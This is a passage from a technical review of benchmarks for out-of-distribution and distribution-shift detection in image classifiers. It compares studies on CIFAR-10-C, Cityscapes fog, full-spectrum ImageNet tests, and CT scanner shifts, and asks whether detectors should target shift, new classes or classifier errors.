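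AUROC rises at every step for twelve of the fifteen kinds of damage. The correlations in the last column, calculated from the paper's figures, are excellent overall, but a benchmark that reported only correlations would omit large differences in how well the classifier's score detects damage. Brightness and contrast both have a correlation of 1.00, yet at the highest severity the score separates 89% of pairs correctly for contrast and 58% for brightness. At severities 1 and 2, it can hardly distinguish brightened images from clean ones. Glass blur has the worst correlation in the table, but it is easier to detect at its weakest level than brightness is at its strongest.

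Of the three exceptions, the fall for motion blur is about as large as the standard error of the figures, while the falls for snow and glass blur are larger. For snow, all eight scores that Chau and colleagues report fall by around three points between severities 2 and 3. Since all eight are computed from the same softmax output, the cause is more likely to be the images or the classifier than any one formula. Snow at severity 3 may disturb this classifier less than snow at severity 2, in which case the severity labels are in the wrong order for it. The classifier's accuracy at each severity would help to test this explanation.

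The results for Gaussian noise look better than those of the 2023 benchmark, where MSP's noise correlations on the two CIFAR datasets averaged near zero. But the noise in CIFAR-10-C is far weaker. Hendrycks and Dietterich's code for it uses standard deviations of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For an image that uses the full range of pixel values, all five severities fit within the benchmark's first step, from a ratio of 0 to 0.1. Both sets of results could be correct, since a softmax score could track noise up to 0.10 and reverse at 0.3. The small steps between the last three severities probably also explain why AUROC levels off near 80.

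These results all come from one trained classifier. The standard errors, mostly about 0.1, account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs, which was large for some detectors in the first 2023 paper.

### A score that reverses by construction

Chau and colleagues mainly study conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The tester chooses an error level, such as 10%, and the method sets a threshold so that the set should contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on data like the calibration images. A large set seems to indicate uncertainty, so one would expect damaged images to get larger sets.

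At the 10% error level, the opposite happened. The average AUROC over the 75 conditions was 41.4, so damaged images usually looked more certain than clean ones. Against SVHN's house numbers, the AUROC was only 19.5. This happened because every set at this level contained either one label or none. Suppose the threshold is a probability of 0.95. A clear photograph of a truck, with a probability of 0.99 for "truck", gets a set of one label. A blurred photograph, with 0.60 for "truck" and 0.30 for "car", gets an empty set. The blurred image is more doubtful, but its set is smaller, so a score based on set size ranks it as more certain.

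At the 1% error level there were no empty sets, and the average AUROC was 65.3. The mistake is easy to understand once pointed out, unlike Gram's response to noise. It shows that changing one setting can reverse a detector's response, even with the same classifier and images.

### A better detector of new classes can be worse at detecting damage

In *GEM-FI*, Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) also used CIFAR-10-C, with nineteen kinds of damage at the same five severities. They trained classifiers to estimate how much evidence supports each prediction, and to reduce that estimate for unusual features. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 50 for random guessing when there are equal numbers of clean and damaged images. The average AUPR over the nineteen kinds generally rose with severity.

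The full GEM-FI method beat the earlier DAEDL on the usual test with SVHN, with an AUPR of 91.3 against 85.5. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 2, GEM-FI scored 59.4, below both DAEDL at 63.2 and the plain largest softmax probability at 61.9. In 2023, CODE showed the opposite mismatch, doing better on perturbations than on separate OOD datasets.

Mohammed and colleagues argue that uncertainty need not rise reliably when an image is only mildly damaged, because the image can still contain enough evidence for the right class. That is a reasonable defence of their method, but it depends on whether a detector should respond to such images.

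### Noise, white pixels and fog on the road

The steadiest results come from street scenes. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) used a network trained to label every pixel in the Cityscapes street photographs as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They averaged each channel of the network's features over the whole image and fitted a mixture of bell curves to the averages from the training images. A new image gets a high confidence score if its averages fall where the training averages are dense.

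They then simulated two sensor failures. One was Gaussian noise at 50 evenly spaced strengths, and the other was a box of white pixels in 20 sizes, covering 0.7% to 11.9% of the image. At each level they measured AUROC and FPR95 against undamaged images.

| Damage | Levels | AUROC, Spearman | AUROC, Pearson | FPR95, Spearman | FPR95, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 50 | 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.97 | −0.74 |
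| White box | 20 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −1.00 | −0.91 |

The near-perfect Spearman correlations show that damaged images became easier to detect at almost every step. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, is much lower for noise, so equal increases in noise did not produce equal increases in AUROC.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because of the box sizes they cover. Schmidt and colleagues left out larger boxes because the detector already separated them perfectly, and smaller ones because it didn't detect them reliably. They therefore measured the correlation only over sizes where AUROC could still change. This is a sensible way to study the transition, but a benchmark with levels fixed in advance, like the 2023 one, can't be tailored to one detector. Including the larger boxes would have added ties at 100, and including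 the smaller ones might have added erratic AUROC values.

Second, the noise is extremely weak. Its standard deviation runs from 0.001 to 0.01, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most a tenth of the benchmark's first step. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart, so the weakest noise is smaller than the gap between neighbouring levels. This detector is very sensitive, but the test gives little evidence of how it would respond to noise a person could see.

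Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their method both detects sensor failures and ranks their severity. The evidence supports this for groups of images but not for single photographs, whose scores can be much less reliable, as the rain clips in *DRIVE-C* showed.

The fog test had only three levels. On Cityscapes, AUROC rose from 67.8 in light fog to 87.2 in medium fog and 98.5 in heavy fog, while the network's accuracy at labelling pixels fell. Three results would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence, but the increase is large. When Schmidt and colleagues added the same three levels of fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads, AUROC was 60.5, 70.3 and 88.2. Heavy fog was about as detectable there as medium fog was on Cityscapes.

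Schmidt and colleagues also tested a simpler score from the same network, its uncertainty averaged over all the pixels in an image. This score had an AUROC of 50.2 on the main foggy test set, no better than guessing, and 9.5 on photographs of Indian roads. In about nine pairs out of ten, average uncertainty was lower for the Indian scene than for a street like those in the training data. The score based on features had an AUROC of 99.8 on the same Indian photographs. This agrees with the 2023 results for noise on ImageNet, where detectors that used features directly did better than those that used the classifier's output.

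### When the unfamiliar images are damaged too

Each test so far has compared clean images with damaged versions from the same dataset. Other researchers start with two different datasets, or with familiar and unfamiliar objects, and damage one group or both. Their results may concern something else, even when they look like evidence for or against the benchmark.

| What the tester damages | What the comparison measures |
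|---|---|
| ID images, compared with clean ID images | whether the detector notices the damage |
| ID and OOD images | whether it can still tell familiar from unfamiliar content through the damage |
| Only OOD images, compared with clean ID images | whether damage makes unfamiliar content easier or harder to reject |

A detector can fail the first test and improve on the second. Suppose noise raises a detector's average confidence from 0.70 to 0.85 on ID images and from 0.60 to 0.65 on OOD images. The benchmark would count the rise on ID images as a failure, because confidence rose as the images got worse. But the gap between the two groups has doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20. If the spread of the scores stays the same, the detector separates the groups better with the noise than without it.

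In the foggy version of Lost and Found, the damage affects both groups, because fog covers the unfamiliar obstacles and the familiar road that the network has to distinguish them from. Schmidt and colleagues tested two networks, U3HS and P2F, and measured average precision, which is higher when the pixels that a network rates as most unusual belong to obstacles.

| Fog | U3HS, average precision | U3HS, FPR95 | P2F, average precision | P2F, FPR95 |
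|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 |
| Light | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 |
| Medium | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 |
| Heavy | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 |

P2F's average precision improved slightly with each increase in fog, possibly because fog hides distant buildings and signs that would otherwise cause false alarms, while leaving nearby obstacles visible. U3HS got worse as soon as there was any fog, then recovered a little on FPR95 as the fog thickened. Neither result shows whether the networks detected the fog, so the results don't support or contradict the benchmark's assumption that a larger perturbation should lower confidence.

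In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) applied 22 types of damage to the OOD images only, which they grouped as geometric changes, blur, noise, photometric changes and weather. They used clean CIFAR-10 images as the ID data and measured FPR95. They expected any damage to make an OOD image easier to reject, since the training images were clean.

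Damage sometimes had the opposite effect. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, blur and geometric changes made FPR95 around five times as high on two sets of ordinary photographs, VOC12 and ImageNet. Without damage the rates were 10.8% and 7.3%, so the detector went from accepting roughly one image in ten to accepting about half of the VOC12 images and over a third of the ImageNet ones. On MNIST digits and a set of photographs from the internet, the same kinds of damage modestly reduced the rate. (The rate on the internet photographs was already 76.5%, so it had no room to rise fivefold.)

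The increase fits the 2023 results for MDS, which also uses the Mahalanobis distance and whose confidence also rose as images became blurrier. Whatever raises its confidence on blurred ID images could also make it mistake blurred OOD images for ID. The two studies used different classifiers, so together they are stronger evidence of a weakness in the method than either is alone. But the MNIST result shows that the effect of blur depends on the original image.

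Song and colleagues also tested images of pure random noise, which is roughly where a noise scale ends. Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the classifier on extra OOD images, rejected all of the Gaussian noise when the classifier was a Wide ResNet but accepted 99.5% of it when the classifier was a DenseNet. ODIN accepted less than 15% of noise images when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset and 100% when it was Tiny ImageNet. In the 2023 papers, Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that results depended on the classifier when they replaced a ResNet50 with a VGG19.

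### Gram does well on a different kind of corrupted image

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) introduce a dataset of 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly food, taken by an industrial sorting machine. One of their OOD sets has 500 images of each of 25 artificial types, including simulated camera failures and transmission errors. They tested 22 detectors and averaged the results over four classification tasks, two network designs and three training runs. This comparison has no severity levels, but it includes several detectors from the 2023 benchmark.

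| Detector | AUROC on artificial images | Noise score in the 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gram | 99.9 | −1.00 |
| ViM | 96.4 | 0.93 |
| KNN | 94.0 | 0.46 |
| MDS | 89.7 | 1.00 |
| MSP | 77.7 | −0.27 |
| Energy | 69.3 | 0.10 |
| GradNorm | 61.3 | −0.03 |

ViM does well on both tests, while detectors that rely on the classifier's output do less well. Gram's results clearly differ between the tests. Its confidence rose at every step as CIFAR images became noisier, but here it rejects artificial images almost perfectly.

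The two results can both be right. The artificial images include many kinds of failure besides noise, and most look nothing like a nut or a grain of wheat. The photographs are also unusually uniform, with single objects on a plain blue background. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this uniformity gives the network more orderly features, which favours detectors that examine those features. Gram may therefore have a problem with noise on small, varied photographs rather than with corrupted images in general. Running Gram on these photographs with noise added in steps would test this directly.

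### How much of the benchmark have others reused?

Incorvaia and colleagues came closest to reusing the benchmark, since they cited the first 2023 paper and applied the same four kinds of perturbation. But they tested dissimilarity measures instead of detectors, and two of the three researchers had worked on the original. Chau and colleagues and Mohammed and colleagues used the severity levels of CIFAR-10-C, which has no rotations, and Schmidt and colleagues chose their own levels.

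These studies independently support the general finding that scores often, but not always, follow the strength of the damage. None of them repeats the original test by running the fourteen detectors on its five scales. They don't check the ranking that put CODE first, and they can't show whether Gram would respond to noise in the same way with another CIFAR classifier.

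## Should a detector respond when the object is still recognisable?

A detector scores higher on the perturbation benchmark if it loses confidence even at the mildest settings, where a person would hardly notice the change and the classifier may still be right. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should respond to such images.

Xu-Darme and colleagues reward shift detection, in which confidence falls with any departure from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues favour new-class detection, in which a low score is correct only for classes absent from training. A third group cares about error detection, in which a low score is correct when the classifier gets the answer wrong, whatever the reason.

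### One darkened test set, three verdicts

Take five test images and darken each one slightly. Suppose the classifier gets the first four right and the fifth wrong, both before and after darkening, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Add four undamaged images of new classes. A detector gives these invented confidence scores:

| Images | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.70 |
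| Darkened | 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.75, 0.58 |
| New classes | 0.82, 0.72, 0.65, 0.50 |

Average confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.77 as the images darken, which is what the perturbation benchmark wants.

The usual test for new-class detection compares clean images with images from new classes. The clean image has the higher score in 18 of 20 pairs, so AUROC is 90. Full-spectrum evaluation also counts the darkened images as ID. They score higher than the new-class images in only 15 of 20 pairs, which lowers the combined AUROC to 82.5.

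Error detection compares the scores of correct and wrong predictions on the ten familiar images. All eight correct predictions score higher than both wrong ones, so AUROC is 100.

Now suppose a second detector ignores the darkening and gives each darkened image the same score as its clean version.

| Test | Detector that responds | Detector that ignores darkening |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, clean to darkened | 0.87 to 0.77 (passes) | 0.87 to 0.87 (fails) |
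| Full-spectrum AUROC | 82.5 | 90 |
| AUROC, right against wrong predictions | 100 | 100 |
| Correct predictions rejected at a threshold of 0.86 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The last row shows a problem that AUROC does not measure. On the clean images, a threshold of 0.86 accepts the four correct predictions and rejects the error. On the darkened images, the first detector rejects three correct predictions at the same threshold. A threshold of 0.72 would have worked on both sets, but someone choosing a threshold from the clean images alone would have no reason to prefer it.

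### What full-spectrum tests penalise

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting altered images as in-distribution. First, a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an altered picture of a dog unknown. Second, systems often make no prediction on inputs that a detector flags, so false alarms discard correct predictions.

For ImageNet, they added three kinds of images to the ID test set: damaged photographs from ImageNet-C, drawings, toys and other renditions from ImageNet-R, and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2. AUROC against near-OOD data fell by more than ten points for most detectors. MSP fell from 76.0 to 60.8. MOS, which sorts classes into groups before choosing one, fell less than most, from 72.9 to 66.2.

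Detectors did worse on the added images than these averages suggest. The new AUROC is a weighted average over the original 45,000 ID images and the roughly 50,000 added ones, so for MSP the added images alone must have an AUROC of about 47. MSP therefore tended to assign slightly lower confidence to a familiar object in an unusual style or condition than to an object from a new class.

However, the same arithmetic weakens the objection about lost predictions. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the original ID images to 54.4% on the enlarged set, so it was right on only about 35% of the added images. A system that declined to classify any of them would lose some 17,000 correct answers and avoid about 33,000 wrong ones. A person may recognise the objects, but this classifier usually doesn't, and the full-spectrum test still penalises a detector for rejecting the images. The objection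 about human judgement is stronger, because if a user reads the flag as "new kind of object", it is wrong for every one of these images.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives full-spectrum results for many of the detectors in the 2023 benchmark. The table compares some of these with the standard ImageNet results of Zhang and colleagues, with AUROC averaged over five OOD datasets.

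| Detector | 2023 perturbation average | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.69 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 15.4 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 82.5 | 66.3 | 16.2 |
| Energy | 0.56 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 17.4 |
| MSP | 0.54 | 81.5 | 67.7 | 13.8 |
| GradNorm | 0.32 | 83.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
| Gram | 0.24 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 4.9 |
| MDS | 0.20 | 66.7 | 58.6 | 8.1 |

The three detectors with the smallest falls have the lowest perturbation averages in the table. Across the twelve detectors in both studies, the Spearman correlation between the perturbation average and the fall is about 0.56, as one would expect if the two tests reward opposite behaviour.

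Part of the pattern arises because Gram and MDS start low and have less room to fall. But GradNorm starts almost level with energy and falls less than half as far, yet its confidence rose steadily as CIFAR-10 images became darker. A detector can therefore get a good full-spectrum result even if it responds to damage in the wrong direction, because the test only measures whether familiar images still score above new classes.

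Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, removes one effect of damage, the shrinking or enlarging of all features by the same factor. It replaces an image's largest feature value with the average largest value from ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. If those averages are 5, 2 and 1, features of 6, 1 and 3 become 5, 1 and 2. Halving the features to 3, 0.5 and 1.5 gives the same result because their order doesn't change.

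With the energy score, RAS reached an AUROC of 86.6 on the standard test and 70.3 on the full-spectrum test. It beat plain energy on both, but its drop of 16.3 points was nearly as large as plain energy's. Changes in the overall size of the features therefore seem to explain little of the full-spectrum test's difficulty.

### The generalizability score

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express the same concern as a single number, the generalizability score. It is the AUROC with altered ID images in the test set minus the AUROC without them. Zero means the alterations made no difference, and a negative score means the detector misclassified altered images as OOD.

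Khazaie and colleagues treated one class at a time as ID and all others as OOD, and measured each image's distance to the nearest training image in the features of a pretrained network. The alterations included 19 kinds of damage at five severity levels. The table gives results for damaged CIFAR-10 images. "Rescaled" means that they divided each feature vector by its length before measuring distances. ViT-L/16 is a large vision transformer.

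| Network | AUROC without damage | AUROC with damage | Generalizability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 89.5 | 70.5 | −19.0 |
| ResNet50 | 90.2 | 82.5 | −7.7 |
| ResNet50, rescaled | 95.0 | 84.1 | −10.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.3 | 92.6 | −6.7 |

Rescaling improved ResNet50 on both tests but made its generalizability score worse, because its AUROC improved more on undamaged images. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50 on both tests and a generalizability score of zero, which is perfect. The score is useful only alongside the two AUROCs it comes from.

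Khazaie and colleagues also count quarter turns among the changes that a detector should ignore, whereas under the perturbation benchmark confidence should keep falling as rotation increases from 0 to 180 degrees. No detector can satisfy both. For example, they tested CSI, which treats altered copies of training images as outliers during training. When they added aeroplanes turned by 90 degrees to the ID images, its AUROC for separating aeroplanes from other classes fell from 89.8 to 52.1, because CSI had learned to reject the sort of image that counts as ID in this test.

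Whether a detector should respond depends on where the images come from. Khazaie and colleagues give the example of a factory that inspects screws. A screw can lie at any angle on a conveyor belt, so its orientation doesn't matter. But a sideways picture from a fixed traffic camera suggests that the camera has come loose.

### A detector that adapts to the conditions

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied fifteen kinds of damage, at the highest severity, to both the ID and the OOD images. The detector still had to find the new classes. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD datasets, with ImageNet as ID.

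| Detector | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| KNN | 75.9 | 37.8 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 |

ViM and KNN, which compare an image with the training data, scored far below chance. They usually rated damaged images of familiar classes as more out-of-distribution than damaged images of new classes. Both detectors had tracked noise almost perfectly on ImageNet in the 2023 benchmark, so their sensitivity to damage may have hurt them here. With CIFAR-100 as ID, however, ViM and KNN scored 62.9 and 65.4 on damaged images, slightly above MSP.

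DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed comparison with a moving one. It keeps two average feature vectors, one for images that it currently believes are familiar and one for the rest, and updates both as unlabelled images arrive. If an image's distance to the familiar average is $d_I$ and its distance to the other is $d_O$, its confidence score is

$$1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$

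An image at distance 2 from the familiar average and 6 from the other scores 0.75. The full method averages this score over several layers of the network.

DART works best when the unfamiliar images resemble each other. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five OOD datasets into one stream, its AUROC fell to 68.1. Its adaptability probably has another drawback, though they didn't test for it. If fog thickened over a road, both averages would move with it, so the score would give little warning of the fog. That would make DART unsuitable for detecting shift, though not for detecting new classes.

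### Counting the errors that a monitor catches

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue that testers should judge runtime monitors, which discard unsafe predictions while a system is in use, by how well they discard wrong predictions rather than by either of these two goals. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD data didn't identify the one that caught errors best.

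Perfect detectors of new classes, image shifts and classification errors would flag different images. Suppose a classifier sees 900 familiar images and 100 images of new classes. It misclassifies 45 of the familiar images and necessarily all 100 of the new ones, for a total of 145 errors. A perfect new-class detector catches 100 of these errors and misses the other 45. If 200 of the familiar images are slightly dark but correctly classified, a perfect shift detector also discards those 200 correct predictions.

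The main reply to Guérin and colleagues is that testers can count errors only on labelled images from conditions that someone thought to include. A monitor that catches every error caused by fog and darkness may miss those caused by a cracked lens, and a test without cracked-lens images would not reveal this. A shift detector needs no list of known failures, because it compares new inputs with the training data.

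This reply is right about the limits of testing, but it doesn't show that shift is the better target. A shift detector can also fail in an untested condition, as Gram did when noise raised its confidence. The reply also leaves open what a user should do with an alarm about images that the classifier classifies well.

The perturbation benchmark uses images from labelled test sets, so a tester could find the setting at which the classifier first gets each image wrong and check whether confidence has fallen by that point.

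### Weighing a shift by its effect on the classifier

A detector can also try to estimate whether a shift matters without seeing any labels for the new conditions. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, start from a classifier's output $f$, such as the probability of the predicted class, and the density $p$ of the training data. For an image $x$ they calculate

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

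The gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction of pixel changes that raises the output fastest, and $\Delta f$ measures the output's curvature. The gradient $\nabla \log p$ points towards images more typical of the training data. Nobody knows $p$ for real photographs, so a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, estimates this direction.

Under mild conditions, $\mathcal{L}f$ averages to zero over the training distribution. Over a shifted distribution with density $q$, its average is

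$$-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The second factor describes how the data have shifted. The product is zero wherever the shift is perpendicular to $\nabla f$, so changes that don't affect the classifier's output don't contribute to the score.

Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers that follow a standard bell curve around (0, 0), and the model computes $f = x_2 - x_1$. The formula then reduces to $x_1 - x_2$. If the data move to (7, 7), the average score is still 0, because the difference between the numbers hasn't changed. If they move to (7, −7), the average is 14. Both shifts are the same length, so a detector that uses only the density of the training data couldn't distinguish them.

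Kozyra and Reinert ran this kind of test with a small trained network, shifting the data by the same distance in each direction. The score was most extreme in the directions where the network's predictions were worst, while the likelihood of the data under the training distribution hardly varied.

They found the same contrast with handwritten digits. Moving a digit within a larger frame left both accuracy and the score unchanged. Rotating it reduced accuracy, and the score rose as accuracy fell. Scores based on likelihood didn't distinguish the two kinds of change.

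TASTE responds to shifts that change the model's output, which is not a direct measure of error because sometimes the output should change. A model that computed $x_2 - x_1$ exactly would be right at (7, −7), yet the average score there would be 14. The trained network made errors in that direction because it had seen no such inputs. TASTE works as an error detector only when changes in the output tend to be mistakes.

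Its results on standard tests are mixed. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10.

| Images to detect | TASTE | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.9 | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| Five unrelated datasets | 76.5 | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| Adversarial images | 61.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 |

The CIFAR-10-C result is weak evidence of how well the method serves its purpose, because a detector scores higher on this test for flagging any damaged image, even one that the classifier gets right. Adversarial images are more relevant, since an attacker alters them to cause errors. MSP and energy usually assigned higher confidence to these than to clean images, while TASTE detected them somewhat better than chance.

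TASTE is also slow. It took 122 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 6 for MSP, even though Kozyra and Reinert left out the curvature term for ImageNet because it required too much computation.

### Scanner settings and lost accuracy

The choice between shift detection and error detection would matter less if shifts that are easy to detect were also the most harmful. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *CURE-OOD*, using CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Their models estimated how long a patient would survive, or how long before the cancer recurred locally, regionally or in a distant part of the body.

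They combined these four tasks with four scanner settings to get sixteen task-shift pairs. For each pair, they trained a model on scans from one range of the setting, then tested it on 100 other scans from that range and 100 from a different one. For example, in the slice thickness pairs, the ID scans had 2 mm slices and the OOD scans had 2.5 mm slices.

Accuracy here is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk, where 0.5 is chance. The detector, HazardDev, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average over eight time intervals. The table shows four of the sixteen pairs.

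| Prediction | Scanner setting | Detector's AUROC | Loss in C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local recurrence | exposure time | 64.6 | 0.05 |
| Distant recurrence | exposure time | 64.6 | 0.30 |
| Regional recurrence | slice thickness | 52.3 | 0.16 |
| Overall survival | slice thickness | 54.2 | 0.00 |

The detector detected the change in exposure time equally well for local and distant recurrence, but accuracy fell six times as much for distant recurrence. Over all sixteen pairs, the correlation between the detector's AUROC and the loss in accuracy was 0.05 (Spearman) and 0.26 (Pearson).

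With sixteen pairs, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. The losses are also uncertain, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, or about six in a typical group of 100, and a C-index based on so few events can change a lot by chance.

HazardDev is also a weak detector. Its AUROC ranged from 52 to 65, and its score rises for any patient with a high predicted risk, including one with an ordinary scan and a truly poor prognosis. Detectors designed for classifiers did no better. Energy's AUROC averaged 41 on overall survival, which is below chance. Zhao and colleagues explain that such detectors assume a larger output means greater confidence, which isn't true of these models.

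This experiment provides no evidence of a connection between a detector's alarms and lost accuracy, though a better detector and more patients might reveal one. A hospital would need such evidence before using the alarms to estimate the loss.

### Matching the test to the use

A hospital that wants to know when a scanner's settings have drifted needs shift detection. The perturbation benchmark suits this use because it measures the average response over many images and because an alarm leads only to a technician's check. It doesn't matter much if the predictions are still correct, since the aim is to find the change before it does harm.

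New-class detection suits a wildlife survey that sorts photographs automatically and sends unknown species to a biologist. Full-spectrum evaluation is the better test for this use, because a detector that responded to low light would also send the biologist known species, such as badgers, whenever they were photographed at dusk.

A driver-assistance system that must decide whether to act on a single prediction needs error detection. Its developers should compare right and wrong predictions under as many labelled conditions as they can collect, at the threshold the system will use on the road. They would still need a separate shift alarm for conditions their tests left out.
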